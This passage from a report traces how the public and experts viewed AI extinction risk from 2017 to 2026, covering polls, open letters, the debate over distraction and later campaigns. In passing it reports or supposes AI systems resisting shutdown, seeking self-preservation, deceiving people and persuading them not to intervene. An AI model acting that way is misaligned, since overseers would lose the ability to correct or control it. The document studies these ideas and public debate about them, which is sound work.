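| Risk | Average likelihood within ten years | Share calling the impact "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Major natural disasters | 70% | 27% |
| Large-scale cyber attacks | 69% | 23% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 20% |
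| Weapons of mass destruction | 48% | 38% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 44% | 11% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 44% | 15% |

AI tied with synthetic biology for last of the 15 in likelihood and came second to last in average impact. Respondents still put the probability of widespread harm within a decade at 44%, which is high. The question covered any harm to people, the economy or the environment, so the answers don't show how many respondents had superintelligence in mind. About 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 84% of those asked agreed that it needs careful management.

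Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who directed the survey, also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Of those surveyed, 31% supported developing it and 27% were opposed. On balance, 26% expected it to be good and 34% expected it to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction.

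So by 2018 a sizeable minority of Americans expressed the worry when an interviewer raised it, and many expected the technology soon. They didn't argue about it because most other dangers seemed more pressing to them. Ignorance or ridicule cannot fully explain the lack of debate.

### Four explanations

Apart from the low credibility of earlier decades, four explanations are common. Each makes a prediction that documents from the period can test.

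| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists chose to address researchers and officials | Closed meetings, advice to avoid mass media, money for research rather than campaigns | Serious efforts to reach the public |
| Industry led the news | Stories that follow products and quote companies | Frequent coverage of the risk, or of independent critics |
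| AI researchers disagreed | Journalists and officials waiting for the experts to agree | Quarrels between experts that draw the public in |
| The issue affected no one's life and required no decision | Public argument about jobs, credit or weapons instead | A lasting debate before any product or proposal existed |

#### A preference for researchers and officials

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to a movement that funded much of the work on AI risk, stated its preference for accuracy over reach in *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (2017). Kerry Vaughan, a staff member, argued there that complicated ideas lose accuracy as they spread, and recommended methods that preserve it even if they reach fewer people. He judged a method by how many people it reaches, how much it conveys, the setting, and whether the audience can ask questions. A newspaper article reaches many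 people but can't correct their misunderstandings, which a long conversation can do for only a few.

Specialists had reason to fear distortion, as the *Terminator* pictures suggest. They also worried about polarisation, because a cause that one party adopts may lose the other party's support. An idea that the public first meets in a crude form may also be hard to correct later.

A third worry was a race. If two teams are close to superintelligence and the first to reach it gains a large advantage, both have reason to skip safety tests. Telling governments how powerful the technology might be could start such a race. Bostrom was working on the problem at the time, and the Future of Humanity Institute lists papers by him and his colleagues on openness and race dynamics. The Asilomar guests discussed how to defuse a race but found they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers,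 so Siskind asked readers of Slate Star Codex for introductions.

A more practical reason to talk to researchers first was that they would have to do the work. At Asilomar, some attendees proposed that an AI should treat its rewards as uncertain evidence of what people want, so that it would have less reason to resist being shut down. Siskind gathered that this would mean rebuilding a whole branch of machine learning from the ground up, which voters could not help with.

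The meetings and the fidelity model fit the explanation well, though Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general, not just AI. Other evidence counts against it. Bostrom wrote a book that ordinary shops sold. Musk told a televised meeting of American state governors in July 2017 that AI threatened civilisation and needed regulation. That November, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself helped release *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons made for a mass audience. FLI also published one Asilomar guest's impressions, which called Hollywood storytelling one of the best weapons of change. The preference therefore explains why specialists organised so little public discussion of superintelligence, but not why the public lost interest in warnings it had heard.

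#### News led by industry

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles on AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Such coverage leaves little room to argue about whether to build a technology at all, because each story starts with a company that has already built something.

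Yet nearly 12% of the same articles mentioned Musk, who ran companies and was also the best-known person warning about AI, so relying on industry sources could have spread the warnings as well as crowded them out. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined 30 years of coverage in The New York Times. It found that AI appeared much more often after 2009 and that coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though fear of losing control of AI also became more common.

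Both studies cover only what newspapers printed, but they suggest that industry influenced how the press covered AI and did not keep superintelligence out of that coverage. For example, Gizmodo reported the 23 principles when they appeared and mentioned the risks of superintelligence. But the story was about an announcement, and newspapers have little reason to return to an announcement they have already reported.

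#### Disagreement among AI researchers

Researchers disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Most of those at the Puerto Rico meeting guessed before 2060, while other experts thought it was centuries away. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, and their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. An editor could have used these figures to support either an alarming story or a reassuring one.

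Funding added to the disagreement. In 2016 a speaker at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science called for a tenth of AI research funding to go to studying AI's social impact. Conitzer warned in Prospect that researchers short of funds might not welcome the idea.

Disagreement does not usually keep a technology out of public debate, though. Experts quarrelled over nuclear power and GM crops, which helped bring both subjects into public debate. The same thing briefly happened with AI in July 2017, when Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. Newspapers covered the exchange, but it led to no dispute over policy.

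The kind of disagreement may have mattered more than the amount. Conitzer (2017) reported in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality* that most traditional AI researchers were reluctant to speculate about human-level AI, though they were willing to discuss concerns based on existing systems. He wanted the people worried about superintelligence to have "a place at the table", but feared that too much speculation would drive these researchers away. When one side declines to take part, journalists struggle to report a debate and ministers can easily put the subject off.

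#### No effect on daily life and nothing to decide

Public argument about AI grew in these years, mostly over its present uses. In *It's time for the government to arrange a public debate*, the British innovation charity Nesta called on the government to bring ordinary people into decisions about AI. It specified that it meant AI that might refuse someone credit, not the kind "that will see super intelligent robots destroy humanity". Campaigners for public participation thus left superintelligence out, and most of the people concerned with it were not trying to involve the public.

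Superintelligence's absence from daily life explains the limited public debate less well than the lack of specific policies to argue about. People do worry about dangers they never encounter. In GovAI's survey, 38% called the impact of weapons of mass destruction catastrophic, the highest share for any of the 15 risks, though hardly any American had experienced such an attack. But nuclear weapons come with treaties, budgets and missile bases that people can oppose. Before 2023, no prominent bill or treaty would have restricted superintelligence, and the Asilomar principles were voluntary. Musk asked the governors for regulation but didn't propose a specific law.

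FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which came from the same technology and which most of the public had never seen. Diplomats at the United Nations were already discussing these weapons, and FLI had a film and could demand a ban. For superintelligence, it had research priorities and a list of principles.

The timing also fits, because public attention rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people could try a capable system for themselves. But some leading researchers changed their minds soon afterwards, so the shifting disagreement among them may also explain some of the rise. Still, of the four explanations, only the lack of a decision explains why people who told pollsters they were worried had no reason to do anything more.

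### Was it an academic debate?

Many of the specialists in the debate seem to have worked outside universities, although people often say that it stayed "in academia". The programme of the Asilomar afternoon on superintelligence allows a rough check. Conn lists 15 speakers and panellists with their affiliations, and only five worked mainly at universities: Bostrom, Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Stefano Ermon. Sam Harris was a writer with a popular podcast, and the other nine came from companies including DeepMind, Google and Tesla, from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, or from charities such as FLI and MIRI. One of the six people on the technical research panel worked at a university.

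A charity chose those speakers, so the count may understate the universities' role. University researchers gave most of the grant-winners' talks at the workshop before the conference, and the Future of Humanity Institute sent much of the research staff of one of its Oxford programmes to Puerto Rico. But the grant-winners mostly presented technical work, such as how a program might learn what people value. The wider debate about whether superintelligence was coming, and what to do about it, took place largely on blogs and podcasts and at private meetings, while most AI departments avoided it.

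"Specialist network" is therefore the more accurate term. The network already had access to a mass audience, because it included some of the richest and most famous people in the world and a podcaster with a large following. Its problem was therefore different from that of academics who write only for journals, who might just need to reach more people.

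## 2023 and 2024: open letters bring extinction risk into the news

In 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter gave people who worried about superintelligence a specific proposal to support or oppose, which they had lacked before. In May, another group published a one-sentence statement about extinction. Both made headlines, and pollsters could now ask the public about a concrete demand.

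### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It cited its own Asilomar principles, which ask for careful planning, and wrote that the labs were instead "locked in an out-of-control race". It warned of propaganda and job losses alongside machines that might replace people and take control of civilisation.

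By 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the letter in Fortune, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the institute he founded. FLI later counted 31,810 signatures.

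On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, joined him. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

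The statement did not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency. An executive who signed the pause letter would have been promising to halt his own company's main project, whereas signing the statement committed him to no specific action. This made the statement easier to sign, but it left supporters with no proposal to press on a government. The phrase "global priority" still drew objections. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who opposed the statement in the magazine Noema, took it to mean one of society's highest priorities. They objected to giving the risk that status, but not to research on it.

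### Why people signed the pause letter

Experts who signed the pause letter did not necessarily fear extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories about their views for *Why They're Worried*. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors, engineers and company heads on five continents.

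Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. One, who was anonymous, had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, who had questioned the focus on AI's dangers after Bostrom's talk in 2016, "disagreed with almost every line". He told the students that doomsday was not upon us, and worried instead about phishing emails and about people growing apart economically and in how they see reality. He signed because the letter was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to attract attention.

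Signatories had different audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped to give companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, since he thought a thousand signatures alone would change nothing. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. He said he would do a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously.

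Everyone who replied agreed that AI development was going too fast. Their other worries were disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. The letter gained supporters because people with different worries could all back its single demand, but this made it hard to tell why any one person had signed.

The paper was coursework that nobody had peer reviewed, and it puts the letter's total above 50,000 signatures, far more than FLI's count. About three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not reply, and those with mixed feelings may have been keener to respond than those who simply agreed. The interviews therefore cannot establish what share of all signatories feared extinction, but they do show that some well-known experts signed without fearing it. Many Americans similarly backed a pause without naming AI as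 a likely cause of extinction.

### How far awareness rose

The Existential Risk Observatory asked American adults an open question about the causes of human extinction, and their answers help show whether the signatories got the public's attention. Otto reported the results on the Effective Altruism Forum for four survey rounds of about 300 people each, all recruited through Prolific. The last column of the table shows 95% confidence intervals, which account only for sampling error and treat the respondents as a random sample.

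| Round | Share who listed AI | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4% to 10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8% to 16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11% to 19% |
| Latest (after April 2024) | 24% | 19% to 29% |

The 17-point rise from the first round to the last is far too large to be chance. But the step from 7% to 12% is barely statistically significant, and the step from 12% to 15% could easily be noise.

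This makes it hard to attribute much of the change to the letters. The Observatory held its April 2023 round within weeks of the pause letter, but also soon after the release of GPT-4 and while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The figure barely moved between the second and third rounds, even though the extinction statement came out between them. The largest rise came after April 2024, when neither letter was new.

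Prolific's members volunteer to answer online surveys for money, and they may use AI more than other Americans do. If so, every figure in the series is too high for the country as a whole, and a larger sample would not fix that. The trend can still be right if the kind of person who joins Prolific has not changed much. Otto calls the method rough, because some respondents contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously. He doesn't think 24% means much by itself, but he considers the rise robust.

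Rethink Priorities got a much lower figure in April 2023, the same month the Observatory found 12%. It asked 2,444 American adults, also recruited through Prolific, to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and weighted the answers to match the population. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war, the most common answer. The second least common choice among the specific threats was a pandemic, at 8%.

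The two results are compatible, because a respondent who thinks of nuclear war, climate change and AI, in that order, counts as aware in the Observatory's survey but chooses nuclear war in the other. Together, the results suggest that in the weeks after the pause letter, a small minority of Americans readily connected AI with extinction, and even fewer thought AI was the main danger.

### How wording changed the answers

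In the spring of 2023, competent polls supported both the claim that nearly half of Americans feared extinction from AI and the claim that most hardly worried about AI at all. Rethink Priorities reworded questions that YouGov and Monmouth University had asked earlier that year, and the table compares the results.

| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race (YouGov) | 28% worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects |
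| Probability of extinction from AI | 44% say very or somewhat likely, with no time limit (YouGov) | 9% say at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| Overall effect of AI | 9% expect more good than harm, 41% more harm than good (Monmouth) | 48% expect more good than harm, 31% more harm than good |
| Pause in some AI research | 58% to 61% in favour, depending on wording (YouGov) | 51% in favour, 25% against |

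People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they lose sleep over it. Few people are anxious about AI every day, but almost anyone might call the end of humanity concerning. The time limit in a question also matters, because without one respondents may think of the distant future.

The two polls got opposite results on AI's overall effect. Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may make people think of a hostile machine. It also offered fewer answer choices and interviewed only 805 people.

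Opinion on a pause varied much less between polls. In one version of its question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and added that other leaders disagreed. Support in its poll was seven to ten points lower than in YouGov's, but still twice as high as opposition. So the public's backing for a pause does not depend on one pollster's wording, unlike any single figure for its fear of extinction.

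Wording does not explain every difference between the two polls. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked in very similar terms whether a federal agency should regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. 55% of Monmouth's respondents said yes, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities' later poll. The samples and dates also differed. Rethink Priorities warned that some of its respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot about a subject they had never considered.

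### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

In June 2023 the editors of the scientific journal Nature urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes this line to dispute it. The complaint became the best-known objection to the letters, and stronger versions add that AI companies benefit from the fear.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles in the press. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which wrote the pause letter, so they are not neutral judges of it. With a step about limited attention that Richards and colleagues supply, it runs as follows:

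1. Talk of extinction makes AI look immensely powerful, which attracts investment.
2. It gives company executives a leading part in discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It turns the public's attention towards future dangers.
4. It turns lawmakers' attention towards future systems.
5. Attention, money and time for making laws are limited, so present harms get less of them.

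The conclusion is that biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and other present harms go unaddressed while the companies responsible for them prosper.

#### Investment and executives

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the strongest accusation, that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, and that this excuses enormous spending and deflects democratic control. A company said to be building the last invention people will ever need can also ask investors to overlook its losses.

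Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI, nearly eight times the amount in 2022. But they found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that investors had just seen ChatGPT become enormously popular.

There is better evidence that executives found the subject useful. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes Altman's testimony to Congress that year. Altman proposed licences for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, two issues affecting products his company was already selling. O'Shaughnessy adds that licences would make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones.

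Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down dangers. They also think frightening lawmakers would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Both points weaken O'Sullivan's account of a deliberate strategy, but talk of future systems at the hearing still let Altman avoid awkward questions about existing ones.

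The pause letter fits the accusation less well than the extinction statement does, because it asked companies to stop work. But a pause would have set OpenAI back the most, because it had the most powerful model. Mostaque already ran a competitor and Musk founded one that year, so both could have gained from a delay. That is a reason to examine their motives, but it does not make the argument they signed false.

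#### The public's attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. All were in the United States except 1,500 in Britain who took part in the second experiment.

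The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be.

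Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which suggests that they did not use the scale very literally, since existential harms threaten humanity's survival.

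The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the P value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check such findings, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, which could well be due to chance. The distraction effect was therefore probably absent or small, at least straight after reading a few headlines.

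Months of coverage could have a different effect. The rating scales also let participants give extinction a high rating without lowering their rating for bias, whereas an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

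#### Lawmakers' attention

There is less evidence about lawmakers, and each side picks examples that support its view. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentions civil rights and labour but places its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models. Lawmakers gave some attention to both immediate harms and catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe how they would have spent their time without the letters, and no one has run an experiment on lawmakers like the one Hoes and Gilardi ran on the public.

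O'Shaughnessy describes how present harms could be neglected even if lawmakers considered both these harms and superintelligence. Fear of superintelligence makes AI a matter of national security, which governments discuss in forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented. Discrimination might still be on the agenda, but the people who know most about it would not take part.

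#### Limited attention

Richards and colleagues, one of whom works for Google, argue that some diversion is unavoidable because governments can pass only so many laws a year. They compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which is a real threat to humanity but so improbable that governments spend little on it. They also think the remedies can conflict. A ban on publishing powerful models might keep an uncontrollable system off the internet, but it would also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

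Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs of this kind may exist, but they deny that attention is a fixed quantity, because a warning about extinction can make people more interested in AI's other risks. Regulating present harms may also reduce future ones.

The asteroid comparison works only if a rogue superintelligence is nearly as improbable as an asteroid strike. Richards and colleagues think it very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that a superintelligence would have reason to keep its suppliers alive, and that people would have many chances to intervene before machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could get what it needed without their help, or talk them out of intervening. Neither side can test its view on a real superintelligence.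 The letters were meant to move some attention to this risk, which is worthwhile if the risk is substantial but largely wasted if it is tiny, even if people can worry about two things at once.

### What AI researchers worry about

The letters gave many readers the impression that AI researchers in general feared extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey that suggests otherwise. Her team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

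Three related categories should also be counted. Of the answers, 4.0% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2.0% about advanced AI such as superintelligence, and 1.0% about people losing their power to act. Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most a little over a tenth of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one. That is a small minority, but about as large as the share who mentioned malicious use.

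No single worry dominates the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reached a similar result with different questions. It asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030, and only 26.8% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

Like the public, researchers look much more alarmed when asked a different question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already here. It is therefore wrong to report the London survey as showing that only 3% of researchers fear extinction, since it asked only for their greatest worry. Saying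 that "experts warn of extinction" is accurate for those who signed the statement but misleading about the profession as a whole.

#### Two views among experts

Field emailed his own survey to 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their answers formed two clusters. In one, respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, thought talk of catastrophe was overstated, and wanted faster progress. In the other, they expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

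Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that most aims would lead a machine to protect itself and gather resources. In his breakdown, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (He writes in his abstract that just 21% had heard of it, which does not fit that breakdown.) A third knew as little about the alignment problem, the broader question of how to make AI do what people intend. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such terms.

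Field concludes that explanations of AI safety should start with its basic concepts. This applies the deficit model to experts instead of the public, and it has a similar weakness. Learning the concepts may make researchers worry, but researchers who already worry also have more reason to learn them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Familiarity with jargon is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In the same survey, 43% knew little or nothing of "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning, though many of them presumably used it without knowing the name.

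The sample adds to the doubt. Safety researchers disagreed strongly with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers leaned slightly towards agreeing. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship to which Field himself belonged.

### Voters and experts compared

Most surveys cover either experts or the public, and comparing one survey with another is risky because wording affects the answers. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters the same questions. Both groups rated the likelihood and the impact of 18 possible harms, ranging from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation.

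Voters considered the harms, including existential risks, both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. But both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much worse if they happened.

The researchers do not say which group is closer to the truth. Experts may play down risks that their own work creates, and voters may react to vivid ideas such as terrorists with AI weapons. The expert sample is also weak, because only 1.5% of the roughly 8,000 people invited took part, even with the offer of a $50 gift card. If experts who worry about society were more willing to answer, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

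Voters were also more likely than experts to want AI development slowed, while experts were more likely to want it maintained or accelerated. The two groups agreed more on who should manage the risks. Over half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and other international bodies, while only about 15% of experts and 26% of voters trusted technology companies to do it.

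## January 2025 to June 2026: campaigns outside academia and tests of what persuades

The public heard about the open letters of 2023 mainly through news that scientists and executives had signed them. From 2025 campaigners addressed readers and voters directly, through a bestselling book, a petition and paid advertising, and they found allies in unions, churches and parents' groups. Some campaigners also tested which messages would persuade people to act. The results are relevant to an old dispute over whether campaigns should start with the risk of extinction or with concerns about jobs and children.

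### A book for the general public

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers cannot choose or check the goals of the systems they train, that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one.

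The launch took this argument to people who were unlikely to read a MIRI paper. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) lists a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, an excerpt in The Atlantic and the book's inclusion in the autumn reading picks of AARP, an American organisation for older people. Soares also appeared on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. During its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before.

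The book reached seventh place on The New York Times's list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on its hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These ranks show how the book sold relative to others that week, but not how many people read it or agreed with it.

Scott Siskind, the blogger who had attended the Asilomar conference, previewed the book in *Book Review* and described a quarrel among people who worry about AI. "Incrementalists" want a moderate tone, which keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and officials. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might turn against AI if someone put the case bluntly. Siskind noted that each side sincerely believes what it says and also thinks its own message is better publicity.

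### A ban that depends on public consent

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

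Unlike the six-month pause FLI asked for in its 2023 letter, this prohibition has no end date. Neither that letter nor the extinction statement gave the public a part in the decision.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named a duke and a computer scientist among the signatories of an open letter. Others included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later put the total at 134,015, about four times the number for the pause letter.

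The signatories' comments in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) show that they had different reasons for joining. Yoshua Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted companies to quickly develop tools for curing diseases, but called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements, objections that apply to products already on sale.

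Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes only the first condition. Under the second, the prohibition would stay in force if most people did not want a superintelligence, even if every expert agreed that it would be safe.

The second condition is also vague. It could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and it is unclear whether people outside the country doing the work would count. A one-sentence statement can reasonably leave such details to lawmakers, but without a definition, a company could commission a flattering poll and claim public consent, while an opponent could keep demanding more.

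### What Americans told FLI's pollster

FLI published its own survey alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online and by text message between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Unlike many pollsters, Bryson Gillette defined its terms, telling respondents that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It gave examples, such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It added that many researchers expect a very fast step from expert-level to superhuman AI, perhaps within weeks.

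| View of how superhuman AI should be developed | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | about 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows add up to the 64% that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put in its headlines. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", according to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Max Tegmark, FLI's president, therefore claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes undecided people and roughly one in ten who would leave superhuman AI to normal business. The 64% is a fairer summary, and it is still four times the share in favour.

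The sponsor's interest is a reason to check whether the description steered people's answers. On one point it evidently did not, because respondents read that many researchers believe expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, but few thought so themselves.

A bigger problem is that some respondents agreed with almost any approach. They rated several separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

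#### Knowledge and worry

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on what they knew about current AI. Of those with high scores, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This appears to support the deficit model as campaigners would apply it, since people who know more seem to worry more.

But the score partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain. Respondents earned points for answering that AI can already deceive people and take steps to prevent a shutdown. Anyone who believes both has a reason to fear a more capable system, and someone who distrusts AI in general might guess those answers correctly.

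By contrast, 46% of people who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, which made them more open to it than most. They may have been overconfident, or they may have understood the technology and liked it. Either way, the survey does not show that teaching people about AI would alarm them.

### Unions, churches and parents

In February 2026 FLI started Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. FLI wanted to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley", according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

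A coalition of organisations followed on 4 March with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Its drafters wrote it over several workshops, and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The coalition included unions and religious groups, whereas outsiders had not helped to settle the Asilomar principles.

| Camp | Some of those who endorsed it | Principles closest to their concerns |
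|---|---|---|
| Unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Shared prosperity, and democratic support for major changes to work |
| Churches and faith groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Protection of families and faith communities, and no legal personhood for AI |
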